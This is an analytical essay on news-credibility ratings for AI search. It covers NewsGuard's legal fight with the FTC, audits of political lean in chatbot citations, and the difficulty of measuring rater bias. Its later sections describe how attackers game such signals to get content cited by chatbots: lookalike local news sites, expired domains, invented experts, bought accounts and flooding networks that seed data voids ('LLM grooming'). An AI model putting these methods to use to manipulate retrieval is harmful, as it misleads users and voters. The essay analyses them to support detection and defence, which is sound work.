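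In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon afterwards became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told technology companies that NewsGuard belonged to a "censorship cartel", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The same month Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and soon its chairman, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. In December he added that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass.

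NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the FTC, replies that the criteria take no account of politics. It points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. Newsmax, a conservative network that campaigned against NewsGuard, scores below several other conservative outlets, including Fox News and the *National Review*.

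These comparisons rule out a bias that puts every conservative site below every liberal one. But NewsGuard chose the pairs, and a rater could take ten points off every conservative site and still leave some ahead of liberal ones.

The left has complained too. Consortium News, a left-leaning website with a low rating, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025 because it considered the rating protected opinion. The ruling allows NewsGuard to publish the rating but does not establish that the rating is correct. NewsGuard also says that, within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of favoring them. Criticism from both sides is weak evidence of fairness, because one of the critics may be right.

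Small independent outlets have a complaint about credibility ratings, whatever their politics. NewsGuard gives points for publishing corrections and naming owners and editors, which a staffed newsroom can do routinely and a lone writer may neglect without being any less accurate. If political dissenters, left or right, more often run small sites, a neutral disclosure rule will lower their average score.

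### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered NewsGuard's ratings, methods, customers and finances since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC in January 2026 to cancel the demand.

Ferguson gave the agency's reasons that March in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had agreed to withhold advertising from sites that shared lists marked as unsuitable. An advertiser may usually avoid any site it chooses, but competitors who agree to avoid the same sites may break antitrust law. The FTC had issued 17 demands, including some to trade associations and advertising agencies. Ferguson argued that NewsGuard would therefore have received one whatever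 it had published, and that his earlier remarks only described his enforcement priorities. He cast the only vote because the other commissioner had recused himself, according to Columbia Gorge News.

NewsGuard considers the antitrust purpose a pretext. It says it has less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, and that its legal costs had reached almost 30% of its revenue from those tools. It also quotes an April 2025 interview in which Ferguson described how regulators can run up a company's costs until obeying is the easiest option.

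Meanwhile, the FTC had agreed in June 2025 to let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic, provided that the merged company did not steer advertising according to publishers' political views. The FTC said this would prevent coordination while leaving individual advertisers free to choose where to advertise. After comments from Newsmax, the British channel GB News and others, the final version of the condition, in September, extended "political or ideological viewpoints" to cover views about the truth of news reporting and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

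This wording matters more for credibility ratings than the demand for documents does, because under it, a judgement that a site is inaccurate counts as a political view. Ferguson says commenters feared the original wording would not stop the collusion, and he notes that the order doesn't name NewsGuard. NewsGuard still calls the order a blacklist, because it sells scores of sites' journalistic standards.

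NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026, accusing it of violating the company's rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches. On April 15 the FTC and eight states announced settlements with three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC alleged that the agencies had worked through trade associations since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", under which sites could lose advertising for carrying misinformation. The FTC argued that this shared standard let the agencies avoid competing to offer clients better or cheaper protection. The three neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*.

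The settlements bar the agencies from directing advertising based on a third party's journalistic standards. They also forbid lists of approved or excluded publishers, unless a particular client has expressly asked for one (MediaPost, *FTC Targets Brand Safety Under Guise Of Fighting 'Censorship'*). A later FTC settlement with Havas brought the last of the six biggest agencies under a similar order.

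The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard within days of the April settlements. It said the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand and proved that it had not been retaliating. Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, told The Washington Times (2026) that his company had no contracts with the three agencies, which he thought undercut the FTC's claim to be worried about competition.

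Judge Dabney Friedrich soon denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, but she left it free to ask again. At an earlier hearing, she had asked how the FTC had chilled NewsGuard's speech, and NewsGuard's lawyer answered that the company had stopped publishing some reports on domestic misinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. Ferguson maintains in his order that NewsGuard had alleged no such change.

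NewsGuard appealed and in May asked for a faster hearing (Perlman, 2026, *NewsGuard Wants Appeal Over FTC 'Retaliation' Fast-Tracked*). On October 6, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

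A similar case has gone better for the FTC's opponent. On the same day, the agency sent a demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, report that a judge blocked the demand that August, finding that Media Matters would probably prove retaliation. In October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her order during the appeal (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). Ferguson says the two cases differ because Media Matters could point to a particular article as the alleged motive.

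Neither case will establish whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair, because the US Constitution protects biased opinions as well as balanced ones. The orders bind advertising agencies, so an AI developer can still use the ratings. But if several developers agreed on one list of excluded sites, they might face the same objection that the FTC made to the agencies.

### What AI search engines cite

Two audits from 2025 measured the political lean of the sources that AI search engines cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used 24,069 conversations that people had with 12 AI search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. Users chose the questions and could vote for the better of two answers. The models produced 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news sites.

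Yang measured each site's political lean using scores based on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter registrations. The scores run from −1, for a site shared only by Democrats, to +1, for a site shared only by Republicans. He counted sites below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. He measured quality using the combined expert ratings that Hause Lin and colleagues had published.

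| Models from | Left-leaning share of news citations | Right-leaning share | High-quality share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Nearly all the other news citations went to centrist sites, so the typical source was an outlet such as Reuters. But left-leaning citations outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 20 to 1 for Perplexity and 48 to 1 for OpenAI.

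The questions users asked don't seem to explain why left-leaning sites get more citations. Yang analysed 9,098 English-language exchanges, adjusting for the subject and purpose of the questions, the user's country and several other factors. Left-leaning sites still received 18.5% of the news citations in a baseline answer, compared with 2.5% for right-leaning sites. But most of the questions were about subjects such as technology and sport, so the figures are a poor guide to what users see when they ask about abortion or taxes.

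In the other audit, Zhang and colleagues compared AI search with ordinary Google and Bing. Their queries included 2,281 controversial questions, and they used political scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, which range from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The average was left of zero for every service, including the two ordinary search engines, so AI search probably inherited at least part of the lean. Jaidka and Furniturewala's earlier audit, which Yang summarises, supports the same conclusion. They ran more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections that year and found an AI search tool slightly less left-leaning than Google News.

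Zhang and colleagues also found that 6.4% of the rated domains cited by Gemini scored below −5, which they class as far or extreme left. They judged Grok the least neutral service because the sources in an answer had an average score of exactly zero only 16% of the time. This standard is odd because an answer citing sources at −8 and +8 would pass, while one citing a single source at −0.5 would fail. Grok also cited no websites in 82% of its answers, so its score presumably reflects only the other 18%.

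### What the lean scores measure

A score based on who shares a site describes the site's audience rather than its articles. Yang's scale classes the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* as centrist. It classes the Chinese portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, as left-leaning. Presumably the Americans who shared those three sites were mostly Democrats, but that doesn't show that the sites favour Democratic policies. The measured lean also depends on the cut-off between centre and left. If Yang had set it nearer to zero, some large outlets might have moved from the centre to the left, and the same citations would have appeared more left-leaning.

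Media Bias/Fact Check's scores come from reviewers who read each site, so they describe its content more directly. But one small company makes these judgements, and people who distrust credibility raters have no more reason to accept its judgement of a site's political lean than of its accuracy. About half of its ratings had a label but no full score, so Zhang and colleagues used the average score for that label.

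Using the same company's ratings for both political lean and credibility is also a problem. Media Bias/Fact Check gives sites a higher credibility rating for being centrist, so if a researcher used that rating to test whether partisan sites are less credible, the scoring rule would account for part of any link they found.

The political centre also differs between countries. An article defending publicly funded health care might count as left-leaning in the United States but seem unremarkable in Britain. A developer who used an American scale worldwide would be judging other countries' news by the American centre.

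Even with a perfect scale, an auditor would need to know what share of citations is fair. An equal split between left and right is one possible standard, but a system with no political preference could fail it. If a search found 30 relevant articles from left-leaning sites and 5 from right-leaning ones, all equally good, a system that picked among them at random would cite the left six times as often on average. Yang calls his result a liberal bias but acknowledges that he can't tell which part of the system causes it. His figures can't show whether the models treated one side's pages worse, because they don't include a count of the suitable pages that the models passed over.

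### Why a gap in scores can't settle the matter

The same difficulty affects the ratings themselves. If right-leaning sites averaged 60 points and left-leaning sites 80, critics might take the gap as proof of bias and defenders might reply that right-leaning sites publish more falsehoods, and either could be correct.

A hypothetical rater starts at 100 points and deducts 5 for each percentage point of a site's articles that are false. The table shows three situations that would produce identical published scores. Each pair lists left-leaning sites first.

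| Articles that are false | Scores without bias | Rater's bias | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 80 and 60 | None | 80 and 60 |
| 6% and 6% | 70 and 70 | +10 and −10 | 80 and 60 |
| 5% and 7% | 75 and 65 | +5 and −5 | 80 and 60 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which row is true. Equal averages wouldn't prove that a rater was fair, either. If the error rates in the first row were correct, a rater who gave both sides 70 would be favouring the right.

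Ratings can also be biased if fact-checkers examine one political side's articles more often. A formula that counts failed fact-checks would then give that side lower scores, even if both sides made errors equally often and every verdict was correct.

### Tests that can separate accuracy from bias

The most direct test compares sites that make errors equally often. Researchers would draw claims at random from left-leaning and right-leaning sites, remove the names, and have people from both parties check them. They could then look up the ratings:

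rater's bias = score of left-leaning sites − score of right-leaning sites with the same error rate

In the table, this gives 0 for the first row, 20 for the second and 10 for the third. Checkers would need to examine many claims, because finding five errors in 100 claims from one site would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 11% for its true error rate. To distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 8%, they could pool sites and check about 1,000 claims from each side, which would give intervals of roughly 3% to 5% and 6% to 10%.

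A politically balanced panel of ordinary people is cheaper. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate how far they trust each site, and the researchers average the two parties' ratings. This cancels partisan bias only if the two parties' biases are equally strong. For example, if a right-leaning site deserves 50, and Democrats rate it 20 points too low while Republicans rate it 20 points too high, the average is still 50. But if Democrats rate it 30 points too low and Republicans rate it only 10 points too high, the average is 40.

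Separate ratings from Democrats and Republicans may be more informative than their average. If Republicans also trust a low-rated conservative site much less than mainstream news, bias among liberal raters probably doesn't fully explain its low score. If only Democrats distrust the site, that bias becomes a more plausible explanation.

Members of a politically balanced panel may still trust misleading sources whose names they recognise, as Ge and colleagues' annotators seem to have done. Such a panel could help to detect a partisan tilt in expert ratings, but it would be a poor replacement for them. It would probably also underrate an accurate newsletter that none of its members had heard of.

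Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models are politically biased when they rate news sources. Having a model rate the sites instead would let developers score thousands in an afternoon, but it wouldn't remove political bias. A model may also have been trained on NewsGuard's published ratings, or on arguments about them, so its agreement with NewsGuard is not independent confirmation.

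One advantage of models is that researchers can repeat a test on them while changing only one thing. Khan and colleagues found that swapping the names on AllSides articles moved models' choices towards left-leaning and centrist outlets, but there might be good reason to expect fewer hidden errors from those outlets. A cleaner test would be to have a model rate the same sites for a user described as a Republican and for one described as a Democrat. The sites' accuracy doesn't depend on who is asking, so any difference in the ratings would be bias.

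### Bias at each level

Suppose the epidemiologist publishes her vaccine finding in a conservative newspaper. If the system rates publishers and the rater is biased against conservative outlets, her article loses credibility even though it contains no politics. It would lose some even with an unbiased rater if the newspaper's political coverage was careless. A publisher's score applies a judgement about some pages to all of them, so political bias in the score also affects articles about health, sport and the weather.

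If a system rated a columnist individually, her score wouldn't depend on her newspaper's reputation. The system could also give a high score to a careful reporter at a partisan outlet and a low score to a careless one at a respected paper. But an author's record usually contains few checked claims, so activists could badly damage a columnist's score by submitting only her worst sentences to fact-checkers.

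A system that judges individual claims need not consider an outlet's politics, but political bias can still enter through the sources it uses as evidence. If the system retrieves news in the proportions that Yang found, a right-leaning site will usually be outvoted when sources disagree about a fact. Truth discovery would then lower the site's reliability score, so its vote would count for less next time. The same would happen to a left-leaning site in a collection dominated by right-leaning sources. When official statistics can answer a question, a developer can avoid this problem by checking the figures directly.

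Checking claims one by one also misses bias in what an outlet chooses to report. One site could publish only stories about crimes by immigrants, and another only stories about violence by police. Even if every claim on both sites were true, a reader of either would get a distorted picture. Someone reviewing the whole publication is more likely to notice this bias, but deciding how much coverage each subject deserves is partly a political judgement.

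### What could reduce the bias?

The easiest remedy is to publish the criteria, as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check already do. A critic can then see, for example, that a site earns points for being close to the political centre, and a developer can leave those points out. But published criteria can't show whether an analyst excuses a misleading headline on one site and penalises a similar one elsewhere. Outsiders need the evidence behind each decision to check that. NewsGuard's written report on each site includes examples and the site's rating history, which makes such checks possible, though slow.

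NewsGuard gives publishers a right of reply, which can correct factual mistakes before they do harm. It says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with it. The process is still easier for an outlet with lawyers and spare staff than for a lone writer. NewsGuard also judges appeals against its own ratings, so an outlet that objects to NewsGuard's whole outlook has little to gain by appealing. An outside reviewer who didn't know the site's name would be more convincing.

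Mixed panels deal with that objection more directly, because people with opposing politics have to share the decision. But if both sides must agree, many sites will get no rating, in the same way that many false posts on X get no Community Note. It would take less work for a rating company to have a mixed panel review a random sample of its decisions, and to look for a consistent difference between left and right.

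Users could also choose their own raters. The FTC's settlements leave advertisers a similar choice, since an agency may still apply a list that its client requests. An AI system could offer several sets of ratings, or none, and let users who distrust NewsGuard switch it off. Some people would choose raters that agree with their views, and the answers they get would lean the same way.

Most users would probably never change the setting. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which users preferred one of two answers that both cited news. Their choice was not significantly associated with the political lean or quality of the news sources, though they tended to prefer longer answers. Users who pay so little attention to sources will mostly get the developer's default. A developer could reduce that default's influence by answering important political questions under two different sets of ratings and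 telling the user when the answers conflict.

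## How can each signal be gamed?

Raters can tilt AI answers without meaning to, but some people do it on purpose. Once a signal helps pages into answers, it is worth faking, and a political campaign, a supplement seller or a government will probably start with whichever signal is cheapest. Whether the fake pays depends on what it costs and how long it works:

profit = daily gain × days in use − cost of the fake

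Suppose a fake local newspaper costs $300 to set up and is worth $20 to its sponsor each day that AI systems cite it. If they cite it for ten weeks, the sponsor gains 70 × $20 − $300 = $1,100. If someone catches it after one week, the sponsor loses $160. Developers can't do much about the price of a domain, so they have to make fakes harder to pass off as real or catch them sooner.

### Fake local newspapers

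A lookalike news site resembles an independent local newspaper but serves a political or commercial sponsor. The operator needs a domain with a plausible name, a newspaper-style design and some articles, which a language model can write. The site then benefits from the trust people place in newspapers in general and the credibility models assign to them.

Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, a reporter for the public radio network NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon's source code labelled its articles as news and described the site as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Beacon was one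 of ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. The ten were among 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified as a group. Huo could not find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo also reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the deception could be resisted.

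Every story on such a site could be accurate, and then a system that checked claims one by one would find nothing wrong. A reader who opened a single story might not notice anything either. But a list of the site's headlines would show the same politician in all 16, so a system can catch this attack more easily by looking at the whole website.

### NewsGuard's election audit

NewsGuard's analysts tested the problem more widely in an audit that *Politico* published on September 25, 2026. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind, and collected 168 answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of the sites, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the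 text.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot's percentage is based on only 24 answers. The 95% interval is about 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok, so those two probably differ, but the sample is too small to reliably rank the five in between. Gemini's result also suggests that Google's success against the sites Huo found does not extend to every lookalike.

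NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the finding, because it charges $4.95 a month for its browser extension. *Politico* did not repeat the test. The questions concerned races that these sites covered, so random election questions would probably produce such citations less often. The lack of warnings is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how often the sites appeared.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks published much more often in that period, so some of the leftward lean that auditors measure in AI citations could come from what is available to cite. A sponsor may also be able to gain citations by publishing more.

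Local reporters can expose a lookalike, but it takes time. The Alaska Independent registered its domain on May 30, 2026. Ten weeks later, on August 7, the unconnected Juneau Independent reported on it and other partisan publications aimed at the state's Senate race. That delay covers much of a campaign. NewsGuard's yearly reviews would be too slow for a site that only has to last until election day.

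### One person and a team of AI agents

A site can get cited by AI systems without imitating a newspaper or setting out to mislead anyone. Ben Torres Ezrick, a technology executive, filled a website called the Ballot Brief with profiles of thousands of candidates, which AI agents compiled from the web. He hoped to attract chatbots as well as voters. In *The Washington Post*'s tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75% (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*). Ezrick's own data showed that Microsoft's AI systems referenced the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

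Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations. By the *Post*'s second round of tests, it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief, according to a passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). A site's absence from a chatbot's answers one month is therefore weak evidence that it will be absent the next.

The profiles contained mistakes. According to a Chinese account of the investigation, 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026), one listed the Ohio senator Jon Husted as a supporter of a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error to the *Post*. The site also merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. A system that rates authors can also confuse namesakes, but here another program had already merged them, and the retrieval system received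 the error as a fact on a page.

AI-written pages are common among the sources that chatbots cite. In a May 2026 audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The share was highest for environmental queries.

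Detectors make mistakes, but probably too few to undo this result. If Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of human-written pages, those errors would account for less than 2 of the 16 percentage points. The figure doesn't measure how many of the pages were inaccurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that AI-generated text is not necessarily poor, and a careful scientist may use a model to draft an accurate page. A penalty for AI writing would affect both that scientist and people who publish thousands of unchecked profiles, and those publishers could avoid it by paying someone to reword the text.

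### Old domains and borrowed names

An attacker can buy a reputation by registering a respected website's domain after its owner lets it expire. The attacker's site then inherits the old site's links and any rating that nobody has updated. The price depends on the domain and may be far less than it would cost to build the same reputation. Attackers can also rent space on a trusted site that is still running, which Google has tried to stop with its site reputation abuse policy.

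A system can look for a change in a website's registration record followed by a sudden change of subject. If a choral society's website begins to recommend diet pills, the system should reset its score to that of an unknown site. It should not treat the change as proof of fraud, because legitimate owners also sell and redesign websites.

An attacker can imitate a newspaper even more cheaply, by registering an address one letter away from the real one and copying the design. This should fool people more often than software, because a program compares addresses exactly. Software is more vulnerable when the content itself imitates a publisher. In a test reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked chatbots whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French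 magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread.

Meta AI's answer did include a note that it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph. A system could have prevented the error by searching the magazine's website for the story before citing the magazine as the source. That check takes one extra search and works whenever the system can access the publisher's articles.

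### Invented experts and bought accounts

At the author level, an attacker can invent a person. Creating a name, a biography with false credentials and a generated photograph takes minutes. Getting the invented person into real newspapers is more effective, because the publisher's reputation then makes their claims more credible. All three apparently nonexistent experts in Waugh's report had appeared in real newspapers.

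An invented organisation works in much the same way. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, an organisation called Median published a poll showing Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead. Bass cited the poll as evidence of momentum, then deleted her post after the poll turned out to be fake. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026), a 21-year-old recent graduate later revealed that he was behind the operation. A retrieval system that found both Bass's post and Median's own page would have had two sources, one of them a sitting mayor, for the same fake poll.

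To detect an invented expert, a system has to check the person's claims with an independent source. It can check whether a medical register lists the doctor, or whether the university confirms that she works there. A polling firm that has really interviewed voters can supply its questions and raw data. Searching for other mentions of the name works less well, because an attacker can create those too.

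A purchased account is harder to spot because its record is real. Suppose someone has posted accurately about cycling for eight years and sells the account to a supplement company. The buyer gets the followers, the account's age and any score a system has given it. Abrupt changes in subject, writing style or posting hours can suggest a sale, but a buyer who reads the old posts and changes the subject slowly can avoid most of them. Scoring each subject separately would help, because the account's record on cycling would then count for little when it posts about supplements.

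### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

Economists have studied a related problem in online marketplaces, where some sellers cheat a buyer, close the account and open another. If new identities are easy to create, nobody has to keep a bad reputation. When a system starts every writer at 0.50 and lowers one to 0.30, that writer can return under a new name at 0.50. Dishonest writers therefore never have to accept less than the starting score. Only people who keep their names stay below it, including honest people who publish under their real names.

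If liars can replace discredited names, a retrieval system can deter them by trusting new authors less. Suppose a new name costs $10 and one false article earns $500 if the system trusts its author. If the system trusts new authors immediately, a liar makes $490 from each name and can keep buying more. If it trusts them only after 50 accurate articles, which cost $20 each to write, a trusted name costs $1,010, and using it for one false article loses $510.

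An honest newcomer also has to write 50 articles with few readers, because the system can't yet distinguish her from the liar. This is an argument for some distrust of newcomers even when most of them are honest. If the typical newcomer were unreliable, that would be a separate reason for a low default. The size of the penalty should depend on how much a successful lie would earn, so a new blog about dishwashers needs a smaller penalty than a new blog about shares.

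Language models weaken this defence. If a model can produce an acceptable article for 10 cents, the 50 articles cost $5 and lying becomes profitable again. A waiting period adds only limited protection, because an attacker can open 1,000 accounts today and let them age together. Attackers can also buy old accounts. If a trusted account sells for $200, an attacker will buy one instead of doing $1,000 of work.

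A deposit that writers lose for fraud would make fraud more expensive, but would also exclude people who can't afford the deposit. A trusted organisation could instead check each person's identity privately and issue one pseudonym, so that anonymous writers could build a record but not start again under a new one. They would depend on the organisation to keep their real names secret. An established writer could also vouch for a newcomer and lose some of her own score if the newcomer lies, but this would help people with connections much more than people without them.

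### Flooding the web with one claim

An attacker who wants people to believe a particular claim can repeat it on many websites instead of building a reputation. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites (distinct from the old Soviet newspaper). It had about 150 sites and mostly copied material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual language model, reports that the network produced over 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is nearly 10,000 a day, or about 66 per site, but copying takes so little effort that the number implies little about the size of the operation.

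The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM (large language model) grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

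A retrieval system can easily block a known network's domains, but the operators can register new ones, and their claims can still reach the system through other sites. The developers of TildeOpen removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including Pravda's, from its training data, and a retrieval system could use the same list. However, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites. A system that blocks Pravda and trusts Wikipedia could still receive a Pravda claim with Wikipedia as its source, and would have to check the article's citations to catch it.

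### Flooding or a shortage of good coverage?

NewsGuard's figures may exaggerate the danger. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, and that it mixed answers that repeated false claims with answers that flagged them as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran 13 prompts four times each on four chatbots, in both Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% (34 responses) cited a Pravda site.

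The 34 citations came almost entirely from ten narrow prompts. Five were NewsGuard's, and the other five closely followed obscure stories that appeared only on Pravda sites, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. These ten produced citations in about 11% of responses. The remaining three prompts concerned widely debunked claims and produced almost none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a data void, a subject with so little reliable coverage that the chatbot uses whatever exists.

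Alyukov and colleagues provide good evidence of where the problem occurs, though 13 prompts on one day are too few to show how large it is. Their evidence against deliberate manipulation is weaker, because an attacker who understands data voids will write about subjects that nobody else covers, where one page may be enough. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many small gaps whether it plans to or not. They accept that people can create data voids artificially. A user who has just seen an obscure rumour is also quite likely to ask a chatbot the narrow question that leads back to it.

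Later work also suggests that reliable coverage matters. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that none had. The failure rate was more than three times as high without a fact-check (24% versus 7%). Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other outlets also cover, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference.

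Almost any subject is a data void in the first hours after an event. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An attacker who can publish in the last two weeks of a campaign doesn't need to keep publishing for nearly as long as a network like Pravda.

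Reputable publishers can also unintentionally leave retrieval systems with fewer reliable sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. The reputable sites have sound commercial reasons, but a retrieval system that can't read their correction of a false story may find only the false story.

Attackers gain less from repeating a claim if the system counts copies as one source. This doesn't help in a data void, where a topic has only one source and the system has nothing to compare it with. The safest answer there is that the system found no reliable coverage, and developers have to build the system so that it can give that answer and stop.

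### Are chatbots easier to fool than search engines?

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard published a comparison of six chatbots with web access and four search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to each system in mid-July.

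| Tool | Responses | Failed to challenge the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 answers | 12 (6.7%) |
| Search engines | 120 first pages of results | 18 (15%) |

The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time, and the remaining 30 or so answers were partly right. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Microsoft Bing's failed more often than not when they appeared.

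The gap between chatbots and search engines is encouraging but not certain. The 95% intervals are about 4% to 11% for chatbots and 10% to 23% for search engines, and they should be wider because every tool received the same 30 questions. NPR also had to define failure differently for each. A page of links failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one good link and nine bad ones passed. A person who clicked a bad link on that page would still have been misled, so the test may understate how often search engines fail.

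AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates to the search engines, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how the models used their sources. For example, ChatGPT's answer to a question about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president included a note that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But sources still mattered for at least one model, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded.

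Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That is true, but it matters less because the test wasn't meant to estimate how often ordinary users are misled. A more serious limit is that NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every narrative. If the tools could find those fact-checks or similar coverage, the test is weak evidence of how they handle claims that nobody has checked. Wack's results suggest that chatbots do much worse on those claims.

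### Rigging the ratings

Publishers can also try to deceive the raters. NewsGuard gives 25 of its 100 points for disclosures, and a dishonest publisher can fill in some of these with invented names. NewsGuard's analysts contact publishers and read their stories, so this is riskier than fooling a program that only checks for an "About" page.

Public ratings are easy to rig if anyone can take part. Suppose 1,000 ordinary people give a site an average of 40 out of 100, and its owner persuades 300 supporters to give it 100. The average rises to (1,000 × 40 + 300 × 100) ÷ 1,300 ≈ 54. A panel chosen at random from the whole population prevents this, since it would be very unlikely to include any of the 300 supporters.

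Random selection doesn't stop raters from exaggerating when they know that their answers will affect rankings. Suppose Democrats would honestly give a conservative site 30 and Republicans would give it 60, for a balanced average of 45. If both exaggerate as far as they can, giving 0 and 100, the average in this example rises only to 50. But the separate party ratings, which could have helped reveal a biased expert, become almost useless.

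### Which signals cost the most to fake?

Prices vary too much for exact figures, but the attacks differ clearly in what they demand.

| Attack | Main cost | Time before it can work | Best clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page on a neglected subject | Writing the page | Hours or days | No independent source |
| Invented expert | A biography and a photograph | Days | No register or employer knows the person |
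| Purchased account | The account's market price | Days | A change of subject or style |
| Expired domain | The domain's market price | Days or weeks | A new owner and a new subject |
| Lookalike news site | A domain and AI-written articles | Weeks | Every story serves one sponsor |
| Network of copying sites | Many domains and some automation | Weeks or months | Shared wording and shared mistakes |
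| Honest record built in order to lie later | Years of accurate work | Years | Often none until the first lie |

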